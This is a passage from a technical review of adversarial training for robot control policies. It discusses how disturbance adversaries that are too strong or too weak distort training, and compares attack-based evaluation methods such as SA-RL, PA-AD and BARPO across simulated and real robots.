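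Extreme actions may also make a robot less robust, because a robot that needs nearly all its motor power to stay stable has little left for surprises. *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) used a result about linear systems to suggest that robust policies should need less control effort, measured as the mean squared size of the commands. Compared with ordinary training, training with adversarial changes to the physics reduced effort from 1.41 to 0.02 for balancing a pole and from 15.2 to 8.7 for Walker. But effort rose slightly for HalfCheetah, from 5.6 to 5.9, and more than doubled for Hopper, from 2.2 to 4.6. So the size of a policy's commands is a poor guide to its robustness.

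### Keeping disturbances plausible

Mandlekar and colleagues also tried to rule out impossible disturbances. They kept physical parameters such as mass and friction between 50% and 150% of their normal values. When they disturbed the robot's state directly, they moved the result back to the nearest state with joint angles and speeds that the robot could have.

The individually plausible values often formed an implausible sequence. The robot's mass could change from one time step to the next, as in a rectangular robust MDP. A disturbed joint could also jump to a new angle without any force moving it.

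Mandlekar and colleagues also could not tell whether adversarial changes to the physics gave a substantial benefit beyond that of random changes, which already made policies much more robust than ordinary training did. Results varied so much between training runs that the researchers compared only the best of 15 policies for each method. They left tests on a real robot to future work.

### A weakness that recurred on a real robot

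The best evidence that a learned adversary can find a real weakness comes from Shi and colleagues, who in 2024 attacked a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The controller rarely failed in practice and had been part of the winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in underground environments.

Their adversary could do three things:

- change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s, and the turning rate by up to 0.5 radians per second;
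- falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3°;
- push on the feet with a force of up to 15 N, about the weight of 1.5 kg.

In simulation, no single type of attack toppled the robot within these limits, but any two together did.

The researchers could not reproduce the pushes accurately on hardware, so they tested the real robot only with false commands and orientation errors. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and in reality. When they scaled the errors down to 2°, it stayed up in both. This is stronger evidence that the simulation matches reality than a fall alone, because it places the threshold between 2° and 3° in both. Errors of this size are also realistic. On a flat indoor floor, the robot's own orientation estimates were sometimes wrong by almost 3°, although natural errors are not timed to do as much harm as possible.

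Shi and colleagues then continued training the controller in simulation, with a 5% chance of meeting the learned adversary instead of random disturbances. Even with errors of 5°, new adversaries could not topple the improved controller in simulation or on the robot. The controller's average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 m/s, so it had not become noticeably more cautious.

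This is still a test of one controller on one robot, and the paper doesn't give a failure rate over repeated hardware trials. It also doesn't address whether the learned pushes would work in reality, which is an important gap because simulators are most likely to be wrong about contact forces.

### Robots trained against an adversary

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, tested the benefits of adversarial training on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. Their adversary could distort sensor readings and the robot's map of the terrain, and could alter its motor commands, control gains and torques. Training penalised the adversary for each step on which it attacked, so it learned to attack when the robot was vulnerable, such as at the start of a staircase. They compared the resulting policy with one trained by domain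 randomisation over the same kinds and sizes of disturbance, with 20 real trials on each terrain.

| Terrain | Successes with domain randomisation | Successes with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Stairs | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gravel | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Sand | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Grass | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The difference on grass could easily be chance, but the differences on stairs and slopes are less likely to be. In a separate test, the robot had to perform a 48-second dance. It lost its balance after 26 seconds when trained with domain randomisation, but finished when trained with an adversary.

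These results show that the training helped on a real robot, but the researchers never replayed the adversary's attacks on the robot, so we don't know whether the weaknesses it found were real. Even unrealistic disturbances in training might make a robot steadier on stairs. The paper also doesn't report hardware results for more than one training seed, which matters because adversarial training varies a lot from run to run.

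*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) gives less direct evidence. It trained a humanoid called TOCABI with disturbances added to its joint torques. The real robot could walk across a soft gym mat 6 cm thick with the policy from every training seed, whereas with domain randomisation it fell with every seed. The repeated seeds make this a stronger comparison in one respect, but it tests torque disturbances in general and doesn't show whether a learned adversary is worth the extra effort.

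### Checks for exploitation

An easy way to check whether a policy exploits its simulator is to run it in a second physics engine. Engines calculate contact, motor behaviour and the passage of time differently, and Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *PolySim* that randomising mass or friction within one engine leaves those calculations unchanged. They trained humanoid policies in three engines at once and tested them in a fourth, MuJoCo. The success rate was 52.8% higher than with training in IsaacSim alone, so policies evidently do learn behaviour specific to one engine.

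*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) used the same check on nine versions of a simulator learned from data. The researchers trained two policies in each version and ran them in a conventional physics engine. Both policies from three versions could walk there, and neither policy from the other six could. This suggests that the failures came from the simulator rather than bad luck in training, though eight of the versions were compressed copies of the ninth.

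Neither study included a disturbance adversary. To test an adversary, researchers could replay its disturbances in the second engine and treat any weakness that disappears as a possible artefact, but this would miss an error that both engines share, which can happen. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a policy for getting up after a fall coped reasonably well in MuJoCo with pushes of up to 500 N. The real robot got up in all ten trials, but its joints sometimes oscillated afterwards, which the researchers attributed to a mismatch in damping.

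Replaying the disturbances on the real robot is the most direct check. This is fairly easy for false sensor readings and commands, which need only software, but much harder for forces. Physical weights are a repeatable substitute for those forces. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a 31.5-gram drone with extra weights of up to 25% of its mass, including weights on one arm and weights hanging from a tether. But weights can't be timed the way a learned adversary times its disturbances. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones and still gets valid confidence intervals. However, these intervals are for average performance, and a policy with a good average can still perform very badly in the worst case.

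Designers can also limit how fast the disturbance changes, as Marquis and colleagues did for their aircraft. Shi and colleagues allowed each disturbance to change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so a swing from one extreme to the other took at least 0.4 seconds. They also penalised the adversary's network for reacting sharply to small changes in its observations.

Some weaknesses remain even when the adversary is strictly limited. Shi and colleagues invited 100 people with a background in robotics to use joysticks to topple a simulated robot with a simpler controller. Each had five minutes, and only three succeeded. An adversary that could change its attack only five times per second toppled the same robot in 1.38 seconds on average.

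## What goes wrong when the adversary is too strong?

Even an adversary that uses only realistic disturbances can be too strong to train against. In the extreme case it always stops the protagonist, as Pinto and colleagues warned, but training can go wrong well before that point, in three ways:

- The disturbed task is *unsolvable*: no policy reaches an acceptable return.
- The task is solvable but *unlearnable*: some policy would do well, but the training algorithm doesn't find it.
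- Training succeeds, but the resulting policy is over-conservative.

Unsolvable and unlearnable tasks are easy to confuse, because the robot may end up barely moving in either case. An unsolvable task requires reducing the adversary's budget, but for an unlearnable one, a better training method under the same budget may be enough.

### Crossing a bridge

Suppose a robot has to cross a narrow bridge in 10 steps (the numbers are invented). At each step, the adversary takes control with probability α, as in the PR-MDP, and throws the robot off the bridge. Reaching the far side earns 1, falling earns −1, and staying on the near bank, where the adversary can do no harm, earns 0. A robot that keeps walking gets across with probability (1 − α)¹⁰, so its expected return is 2(1 − α)¹⁰ − 1.

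| α | Chance of crossing | Expected return from crossing | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.81 | Cross |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Cross |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | −0.30 | Stay |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | −0.79 | Stay |

Above an α of about 0.067, the robot falls more often than it crosses, and the optimal robust policy is to stand still. If only a return above 0 is acceptable, the task is now unsolvable. More training won't help, because standing still is already optimal for the problem the designer set. Some methods therefore restrict the adversary to tasks that some policy can still solve.

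The threshold depends on the length of the bridge. With 100 steps, it drops from 0.067 to 0.007. So it is hard to tell whether a given α is mild without knowing how many consecutive steps the robot is vulnerable for.

Linear-quadratic control, where the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic, has a sharp threshold too. The objective penalizes the squared size of the adversary's disturbance, and *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) shows that if the penalty's weight is too low, the adversary may use arbitrarily large disturbances. Wu and colleagues cite a known result that RARL can be unstable even in these simple problems.

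### Solvable but not learned

At α = 0.05, the robot should cross. But suppose that before training, it continues with probability ½ at each step and otherwise stops, which ends the episode with a return of 0. With no adversary, it reaches the far side about once in 1,000 episodes. The adversary makes crossings rarer and adds falls.

| α | Episodes per crossing | Falls per crossing |
|---|---|---|
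| 0 | 1,024 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1,700 | 81 |
| 0.1 | 2,900 | 267 |
| 0.2 | 9,500 | 1,600 |

Rare successes only slow learning down. The falls are more harmful, because they push the learner in the wrong direction. Let x be the probability of going on at each step, and let q = (1 − α)x, the chance of going on and surviving the step. The expected return is then

q¹⁰ − αx(1 − q¹⁰)/(1 − q),

where the first term is the chance of crossing and the second is the chance of falling. With α = 0.05, the return is 0 at x = 0, −0.05 at x = 0.5, −0.09 at x = 0.77, −0.04 at x = 0.9 and 0.20 at x = 1. An algorithm that repeatedly nudges x towards a higher return will therefore reach x = 1 only if it starts above about 0.77. From anywhere below that, it moves towards 0 and learns to stand still. Without the adversary, the return is x¹⁰, which rises all the way.

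A learner that starts at x = 0.5 faces this trap at any α above about 0.005, even though a robot that kept walking at that level would cross 95% of the time. The task therefore becomes unlearnable for this learner well before it becomes unsolvable, which happens at α = 0.067. A more sophisticated learner, such as one that began some episodes halfway across, might escape the trap.

### Learned, but too cautious

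The example changes if there is also a safe road around the canyon, so long that taking it earns only 0.3. At α = 0.05, crossing the bridge earns 0.20, so a robot trained at that α is correct to take the road. But if the real α is 0.01, the robot earns 0.3 when it could have earned 0.81 by crossing the bridge.

The road becomes the best choice once α passes about 0.042, which is below the level at which crossing stops being worthwhile. This problem doesn't show in the training curve, because the policy is optimal for the α it trained with. Kuutti and colleagues trained a car that stayed 585 metres behind the one in front, which is a less clear-cut example of the same problem.

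*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) attributes over-conservative policies to a badly chosen range of adversaries, which makes the agent attend to unlikely scenarios. It proposes optimising the average return against the worst few adversaries instead of the return against the single worst one.

### Tuning α on simulated robots

In 2019, Tessler and colleagues measured the effect of α on Hopper using values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, with five training runs per configuration. They then tested each final policy for 100 episodes with no adversary, on robots whose mass differed from that of the training robot.

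In the PR-MDP, performance was best with α between 0.1 and 0.15 and got worse at lower or higher values. The NR-MDP often did well too, but small changes in the settings could change its results radically, and its performance showed no clear pattern across values of α.

One possible reason for the erratic results is that the best policy in an NR-MDP may have to randomise. Tessler and colleagues give an example with one motor and a reward equal to the square of the executed command, so a strong command in either direction is good. If the protagonist always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1, and the reward is (1 − 2α)². If the protagonist instead chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary cannot reliably oppose the command, and the average reward is at least (1 − α)². Randomising therefore raises the reward from 0.16 to at least 0.49 at α = 0.3, and from 0 to at least 0.25 at α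 = 0.5. So whether a task is solvable can depend on which policies the designer allows. The experiments used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns only deterministic policies. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this is suboptimal here, but they did not test whether it caused the erratic results.

Tessler and colleagues then reused the Hopper settings, including α = 0.1, on other tasks. On InvertedPendulum, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, the PR-MDP policy did worse than one with no robust training. They suggest that settings chosen for Hopper may not suit this task, or that the adversary was strong enough to prevent the robot from balancing the pole. The second explanation is plausible because the policy may be able to recover from one bad command but not from several in a row. With α = 0.1, the adversary is more likely than not to take over three steps in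 a row at some point within 1,000 steps.

Performance also dropped when the adversary received more updates than the protagonist. Apart from the protagonist being updated too little, Tessler and colleagues suggest that a faster-learning adversary may have made training settle sooner on a solution that is poor for the protagonist. This would be a case of an unlearnable task, because α, and therefore the best achievable worst-case performance, had not changed.

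### Mild adversaries can help

In most of the other tasks, both kinds of adversary improved performance, even with no disturbance at test time. To find out why, Tessler and colleagues let the protagonist collect experience alone and included the adversary only in the policy updates. The NR-MDP kept most of its improvement, which therefore seems to come from the robust objective. That objective may discourage policies that depend on exact commands. The PR-MDP improved performance only when the adversary also interfered in the simulator. Its takeovers seem to have worked as exploration, because on Hopper the PR-MDP beat the baseline even without the random noise that DDPG normally needs to try new actions.

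The DDPG baseline used the type of exploration noise that had worked best for it, so it was not a weak version of DDPG. But the robust methods had extra settings to tune on Hopper, which gave them more chances of a lucky result there. The gains on the other tasks are better evidence because nobody retuned the settings for them.

### Learning on the ground

A strong adversary also changes what the protagonist practises. Wu and colleagues sampled 50,000 training steps from a simulated two-legged robot learning to run under RARL. In many of them, the robot was hardly moving and its torso was low and tilted, a position in which it learns little about running.

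Their remedy penalizes the adversary for putting the robot in danger. They define a risk R(s), which adds up how far quantities such as the robot's height and speed have passed chosen safety thresholds, and they change the adversary's reward from −r to −(r + R(s)). The robot then spent more of its training upright and moving steadily. Over five seeds, its returns were higher and less variable than with an ordinary adversary. When they instead strengthened the attacks in risky states, training became severely unstable.

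Higher returns during training are weak evidence of robustness, because a gentler adversary leaves more reward to collect. Still, the result suggests that the timing of a disturbance matters as well as its size. A push that a running robot could learn from may be useless when the robot is already falling.

### How the strongest adversary traps training

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of an unlearnable task. Its adversary perturbs observations, by up to ε per sensor reading, but not the dynamics.

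They assume that these errors are never large enough to change which action is best. Under this assumption, the best policy for the undisturbed task is also the best policy against the strongest adversary, so a perfect training algorithm would lose no undisturbed return by training against that adversary. In practice, training against it reduced undisturbed returns by 32% to 72% on four standard tasks.

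Their explanation concerns the *optimisation landscape*, in which each point is a policy and its height is that policy's return. Training moves uphill from its starting point. The adversary lowers each point by the amount it can reduce that policy's return, so robust policies keep their height while fragile ones sink and form valleys between the robust ones.

They illustrate this with a task that has two states, A and B, and two actions. The adversary can make the robot mistake either state for the other. The table gives returns averaged over the two starting states, calculated from their numbers.

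| Policy | Undisturbed | Against the strongest adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Action 2 in both states | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Action 2 in A, action 1 in B | 0.22 | −2.09 |
| Action 1 in both states | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Without an adversary, a robot that starts with action 2 in both states can improve in two steps, switching to action 1 in B and then switching in A. The strongest adversary prevents this by swapping the two observations after the first switch, which makes the robot take the wrong action in both states.

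The adversary can't hurt a policy that behaves identically in A and B. But if the robot shifts gradually from action 2 to action 1 in both states at once, its return first falls to about −0.94, so an algorithm that only accepts changes that increase return won't take this route. Li and colleagues found that about a third of starting policies got stuck at a poor solution, which is the same kind of trap as standing still in front of the bridge.

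### Weakening the adversary under the same budget

Li and colleagues propose bilevel adversarially robust policy optimization (BARPO). "Bilevel" means that the two players have different objectives, instead of one maximising and the other minimising the same return. The protagonist still maximises its return under the distorted readings, but the adversary looks for the distortion that most changes the protagonist's action probabilities, measured by KL divergence, whether or not the change does any harm.

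The budget ε stays the same, but the adversary is less able to cause harm. Li and colleagues prove that small distortions found by gradient steps still reduce the return by an amount at least roughly proportional to the KL divergence. The full method also mixes in the undisturbed training objective. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) had earlier described the underlying trade-off, in which a more rational adversary gives more robustness but makes optimisation harder.

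Li and colleagues trained each method 17 times per task and reported the median policy. Each cell below lists the undisturbed return, then the return under the worst of six attacks, which include the learned adversaries of Zhang and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues.

| Task | No adversary | Strongest adversary | Weakened adversary | Strongest, plus ordinary objective | Weakened, plus ordinary objective (full BARPO) |
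|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,675 / 1,037 | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 3,647 / 2,659 | 5,390 / 1,185 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

On HalfCheetah, a policy trained against the strongest adversary scored 1,079 in its worst test, while one trained against the weakened adversary with the same ε scored 3,337. Unless the six attacks missed a much worse one, a policy can score far higher at this ε than the first one did. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that ε was too large.

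Even with the strongest adversary, adding the ordinary objective is enough to bring undisturbed returns back to normal. The fairest test of the weakened adversary is therefore the comparison between the last two columns. Weakening the adversary makes worst-case return nearly three times as high for HalfCheetah and more than twice as high for Ant, but raises it by only 19% for Hopper and 8% for Walker2d. It slightly lowers undisturbed return on every task except Walker2d.

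Results on Humanoid, a harder task with 348 observed numbers, were similar. Without disturbances, the policy from ordinary training scored 5,227, while the one trained against the strongest adversary scored 551 and had hardly learned the task. Training against the weakened adversary gave 6,177, more than training with no adversary. But adding the ordinary objective to training against the strongest adversary raised the score to 6,035, not far below full BARPO's 6,615. The attacks on Humanoid did not include the two learned adversaries, so these policies may be more fragile than they look.

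BARPO doesn't remove the trade-off between ordinary and worst-case performance either. Its weight κ sets how much the adversarial part of the objective counts, and lowering κ from 1 to 0.1 on Ant raised the undisturbed return from 5,024 to 5,596 but cut the worst-case return from 2,825 to 439. In theory, one policy should be best on both measures, so the trade-off means that training still isn't finding that policy.

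It is unclear how much of this applies to an adversary that pushes the robot or changes its physics. Small sensor errors may leave the best action unchanged, but a much heavier robot may need a different gait, in which case no training method can remove the conflict between ordinary and worst-case performance. BARPO also works partly by making the policy act consistently when its readings change slightly. Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee protection against changed dynamics, where the robot sees its true state and the disturbance comes after it has chosen its action. The robot at the bridge can learn to stand still even though it sees everything correctly, so the trap doesn't depend on false readings.

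## How can one tell that an adversary was too weak?

An adversary that is too weak makes training look successful, because the protagonist's return is high and keeps rising. This makes it harder to notice than an adversary that is too strong, which leaves visible signs such as a robot that stands still. Wu and colleagues plot the protagonist's return during training and treat its steady rise as a sign of robustness, reasoning that the adversary improves as training goes on. But the return would also rise if the adversary had stopped improving, or was improving more slowly than the protagonist. Their separate test with frozen protagonists is better evidence of robustness.

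### Why the training score is ambiguous

Let R(π, ν) be the return of protagonist π against adversary ν, and let W(π) be the lowest return that any adversary with the same budget could force on π. Then

R(π, ν) = W(π) + M(π, ν),

where M is the harm that the adversary could have done but missed. M is never negative, and it is zero only for the strongest possible adversary. Training reveals the sum of W and M, but not either one separately. Suppose two protagonists have the following returns (the numbers are invented).

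| Protagonist | Undisturbed | Worst case, W | Missed harm, M | Training score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 3,500 |
| B | 3,600 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

A scores better than B in training, but its worst-case score is only a third of B's. A low training score is ambiguous too, since it may come from a strong adversary or from a protagonist that can barely walk. The adversary's score adds no information, because in a zero-sum game it is the protagonist's score with the sign reversed.

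One way to compare adversaries is to run each against the same fixed opponent. In their wind turbine study, Quick and colleagues used an expert controller that did not learn, so a lower score for the expert meant a more harmful adversary. This is a useful check, but an adversary can do well against the expert and still fail to exploit the protagonist's weaknesses.

### Four causes of weakness

An adversary may do little harm for several reasons, and each calls for a different check.

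- **The budget is small.** The adversary may already be doing all the harm it can, so only a test with a larger budget will reveal more.
- **It had too little training.** Training a new adversary for longer should lower the protagonist's return.
- **It is stuck in a local optimum.** It has found a mediocre attack that no small change improves. New random starts and different learning rates may lead to a better one.
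- **The protagonist adapts faster.** The adversary keeps learning to beat a protagonist that has already changed. Freezing the protagonist gives it time to catch up.

Sun and colleagues call their learned attack PA-AD and the one from Zhang and colleagues SA-RL. SA-RL barely hurt the Pong player that PA-AD defeated because its adversary was trained too little. Comparing a learned adversary with a simple attack that has the same budget takes little compute and can expose this problem. If the learned adversary does less harm, it has not learned enough. In another game, RoadRunner, SA-RL only reduced the player's score from 46,278 to 43,615, while a simple attack that makes the player's preferred action less likely cut it to 17,012.

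### A test protocol

The following procedure combines the checks that researchers have used:

1. Freeze the protagonist.
2. Measure its return with no disturbance, with random disturbances and with a simple attack.
3. Train fresh adversaries against it, using several random seeds and learning rates. Continue until the protagonist's return stops falling.
4. Keep the strongest adversary and measure its effect again on new episodes.
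5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with smaller and larger budgets, and plot the protagonist's return against the budget.
6. Report the undisturbed return next to these results.
7. Put an ordinary policy through the same test, to check that the attack works on something.

Stopping the adversary's training too early can make a fragile policy look safe. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained an adversary to disturb the steering and acceleration of frozen driving policies. The ordinary policy started with a high reward and no collisions, but its performance dropped rapidly as the adversary learned.

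A single seed is also not enough. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* used ten seeds for each policy. In its tests, one version of the method did badly even against the worst adversary from its own training group, which is a reason to check the old adversaries one by one. Researchers still test with a dedicated adversary, for example in *UACER* (2025), which also varies the robot's mass and friction with no adversary present.

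Step 4 corrects for luck. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on Hopper, the return had a standard deviation of 791 over 50 episodes, so the average has a standard error of about 112. If 100 equally harmful adversaries were each tested this way, the lowest average would be about 280 below their true mean by chance.

The plot in step 5 needs to cover budgets both below and above the training budget, because a protagonist can specialise in one size of disturbance. Schott and colleagues found that drawing the size at random during training reduces this problem. The plot also helps check the attack. A larger budget includes every disturbance that a smaller one allows, so the worst-case return can never rise as the budget grows. If the plotted return rises by more than the noise, the search must have missed a more damaging disturbance at the larger budget.

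If the strongest fresh adversary does far more harm than the one from training, the training adversary missed a weakness in the protagonist. Either the training adversary was weak in general or the protagonist had overfitted to it. Swapping adversaries between seeds can help separate these explanations, because an adversary that is weak in general will also do little harm to other protagonists.

### Policies that were robust until the next attack

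In 2021, Zhang and colleagues showed how much a stronger test could change a policy's apparent robustness. The leading defence against false sensor readings was then the penalty for changing actions that Andam and colleagues later tested. The strongest earlier attack, Robust Sarsa, estimates how good each action is for the frozen policy, then distorts the readings to steer the policy towards a bad one. For their SA-RL attack, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries per policy, with different learning rates and other settings, and reported the most harmful.

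The table shows average returns for policies trained with that defence. The greedy attack changes the current action as much as possible. The last column comes from Sun and colleagues, who attacked the policies again later in 2021 with the same budgets.

| Task | Undisturbed | Greedy | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
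| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| Ant | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |

On Ant, the greedy attack raised the return. An adversary can always leave the readings alone, so an attack that helps the policy has failed. Anyone who used only that attack would have concluded that the policy was fully robust, although the right distortions could make it run backwards. On HalfCheetah, the policy held up fairly well against every attack.

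Zhang and colleagues also proposed a defence that combined training against a learned adversary, the same penalty, and a policy with memory. On Ant, its return never fell below 3,765 in their tests, but PA-AD reduced it to 220.

PA-AD is not always the strongest attack. Sun and colleagues trained a Hopper policy against PA-AD adversaries, and it scored 2,521 against a new PA-AD adversary but only 1,529 against SA-RL. A new adversary of the same type as the training adversary may therefore be too easy a test.

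### Adversaries that see inside the protagonist

SA-RL treats the protagonist as a black box, whereas a *white-box* adversary also has access to the protagonist's internal workings. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) let an adversary observe, at every step, the protagonist's action probabilities, its estimate of its future return, and the activations of the last layer of its neural network. The action probabilities help the adversary anticipate the protagonist's next move. The estimate of future return is useful because, in a zero-sum game, the adversary's expected return is roughly the negative of the protagonist's.

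In a simulated football game against 20 frozen victims, adversaries that could see the victim's network activity did as well after 5 million training steps as black-box adversaries did after 50 million, and ended up stronger. A tester who had used a black-box adversary for only 5 million steps would have underestimated how exploitable these victims were.

If a policy has no memory, its network's activity depends only on what it currently observes. An adversary with the same observations could therefore in principle learn the same attack as one that can read the network. White-box access just makes the attack easier to find, so testing with it is fair even though real disturbances such as wind lack that access. Developers can always give it to their own test adversaries.

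The case for using white-box adversaries in training is weaker. In an earlier version of the paper, *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman trained policies against groups of three adversaries, then tested them without an adversary on robots with 64 combinations of mass and friction. On HalfCheetah, the average return was 1,019 with white-box adversaries, 914 with black-box ones and 902 with none. On Hopper, the averages were 716, 645 and 673. White-box training had a statistically clear advantage in only one of the four comparisons, against black-box training on Hopper, and the averages cover only the best 20 of 40 policies for each method.

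### How rankings change with the attack

More recent tests show that the choice of attack can also change which policy looks best. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, studied adversaries that add up to ε to each motor command, where commands range from −1 to 1. They used four attacks:

- *Random* draws each disturbance evenly from −ε to ε.
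- *Largest* picks ε or −ε at random.
- *Short-sighted* picks the disturbance that most reduces the expected return, assuming that no more disturbances will follow.
- *Planning* assumes that the worst disturbance will follow at every later step.

The planning attack needs a function Q that satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q(s′, a′ + δ)],

where a′ is the frozen policy's next action and δ is the disturbance added to it. Nie and colleagues trained a new Q for each policy they attacked. Their own defence uses a function of the same kind during training, so the policy learns to do well against the planning attack without a separate adversary. They added it to two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TD3. The table gives average returns on Walker2d with ε = 0.2.

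| Training method | Undisturbed | Random | Largest | Short-sighted | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4,324 | 4,283 | 3,992 | 2,511 | 1,319 |
| PPO with random noise | 4,366 | 4,393 | 4,179 | 2,621 | 899 |
| PPO with the new defence | 4,705 | 4,650 | 4,538 | 3,291 | 1,936 |
| TD3 | 3,953 | 3,925 | 3,581 | 1,938 | 740 |
| NR-MDP or PR-MDP, whichever did better | 2,616 | 2,571 | 2,467 | 2,389 | 1,070 |
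| TD3 with the new defence | 4,725 | 4,713 | 4,637 | 4,006 | 1,172 |

PPO trained with random noise seems to do slightly better than plain PPO, except against the planning attack, where it does worse. Policies trained with Tessler and colleagues' two methods look much worse than plain TD3 against random disturbances, but better against the two attacks that use deliberately chosen disturbances.

The disturbance budget used in testing also matters. At ε = 0.4, twice the training budget, TD3 with the new defence still scored 4,463 against random disturbances, but 351 against the planning attack. A plot of score against budget would have been almost flat if it had used only random disturbances.

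The HalfCheetah results show why the undisturbed return should be reported with the others. Plain TD3 scored higher than the better of Tessler and colleagues' methods both without the planning attack (9,745 against 1,461) and with it (2,941 against 676). Comparing only the drops would make TD3 look worse, because it lost 6,804 points and the other policy lost 785.

The new defence had the highest return in every column of the Walker2d table, but Nie and colleagues trained it to withstand the same kind of planning attack that provides the hardest test. Given Sun and colleagues' result on Hopper, a learned adversary unrelated to that attack would be a fairer test.

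In 2026, Andam and colleagues tested each policy against 2,328 attackers using three unrelated attacks: 432 used Robust Sarsa, 600 used SA-RL and 1,296 used PA-AD. Their own defence, Advis, estimates the worst-case return by giving more weight to ordinary training episodes that false readings would make more likely. Each attack column below gives the return on Walker2d against the strongest attacker of that type.

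| Training method | Undisturbed | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for changing actions | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| Training against SA-RL | 6,132 | 222 | 379 | 418 |
| Training against PA-AD | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

If the evaluation had used only the SA-RL and PA-AD attacks, the policy trained against PA-AD would have ranked first. The older Robust Sarsa attack cut that policy's return to 1,624, which put Advis ahead. Advis's lead also depends on the attack budget ε. Under Robust Sarsa on Hopper, Advis scored 2,006 and the penalty method 1,366 at ε = 0.05, but at ε = 0.1 they scored 1,116 and 1,079.

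Rankings can also depend on how researchers combine results from different attackers. When Andam and colleagues ranked five policies by mean or median return over 432 attackers, the top policy was one that some attackers could defeat completely. They recommend using the minimum return, or the average over a small fraction of the strongest attackers. The minimum is the better estimate of W, because an average depends partly on how many weak attackers the tester included.

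Such thorough tests take a lot of computation. This one used about 8,300 processor-hours per task for six training methods, not counting the search for good training settings. Andam and colleagues chose each method's training settings using the same attackers, so even these worst-case returns may be somewhat too high.

### What a failed attack shows

The return against any adversary is an upper bound on the worst-case return W, apart from sampling error. A successful attack proves that the policy has a weakness in that simulator at that budget, but an attack can also fail because its search missed a weakness that exists. A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if the same procedure defeats an ordinary policy, the adversary had stopped improving, and other kinds of attack also fail. Even then, the evidence does not cover larger budgets or other kinds of disturbance.

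Proving robustness requires a lower limit on the policy's return under the worst disturbance the budget allows. Andam and colleagues cite a theorem that gives such a limit for false sensor readings. By this theorem, the loss of return is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that false readings within the budget can cause. But limits of this kind are usually too loose to be useful for long episodes.

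## What do hard limits on the disturbance achieve?

Most of the adversaries discussed so far had a separate limit at each time step. They could push as hard as the limit allowed at one step and just as hard at the next, in the same direction or the opposite one. Such a limit is easy to program, but it allows disturbances that would hardly ever occur, so researchers have also tried limits that link the steps.

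Let w(t) be the disturbance at step t and ‖w(t)‖ its size. The main limits are:

- a limit at each step: ‖w(t)‖ ≤ ε for every t;
- a cap on the number of disturbed steps: w(t) ≠ 0 at no more than D steps;
- a cap on the total squared disturbance: ‖w(0)‖² + ‖w(1)‖² + … ≤ B²;
- a limit on the change between consecutive steps: ‖w(t+1) − w(t)‖ ≤ L.

The cap on the number of steps and the limit on change both also need a limit on the size of the push at each step. Without it, the cap would allow a single enormous push, and the limit on change would allow a push that keeps growing a little at every step.

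Unlike a hard limit, the takeover probability α in the PR-MDP fixes how often the adversary acts on average but not how often it can act in one episode. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best policy in such a problem doesn't need to count past takeovers.

### Drifting off course

Suppose a robot's sideways position x starts at 0 and changes only through the disturbance w, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t) for 100 steps. The table shows how far each limit lets the adversary push the robot.

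| Limit | Largest drift | How the adversary does it |
|---|---|---|
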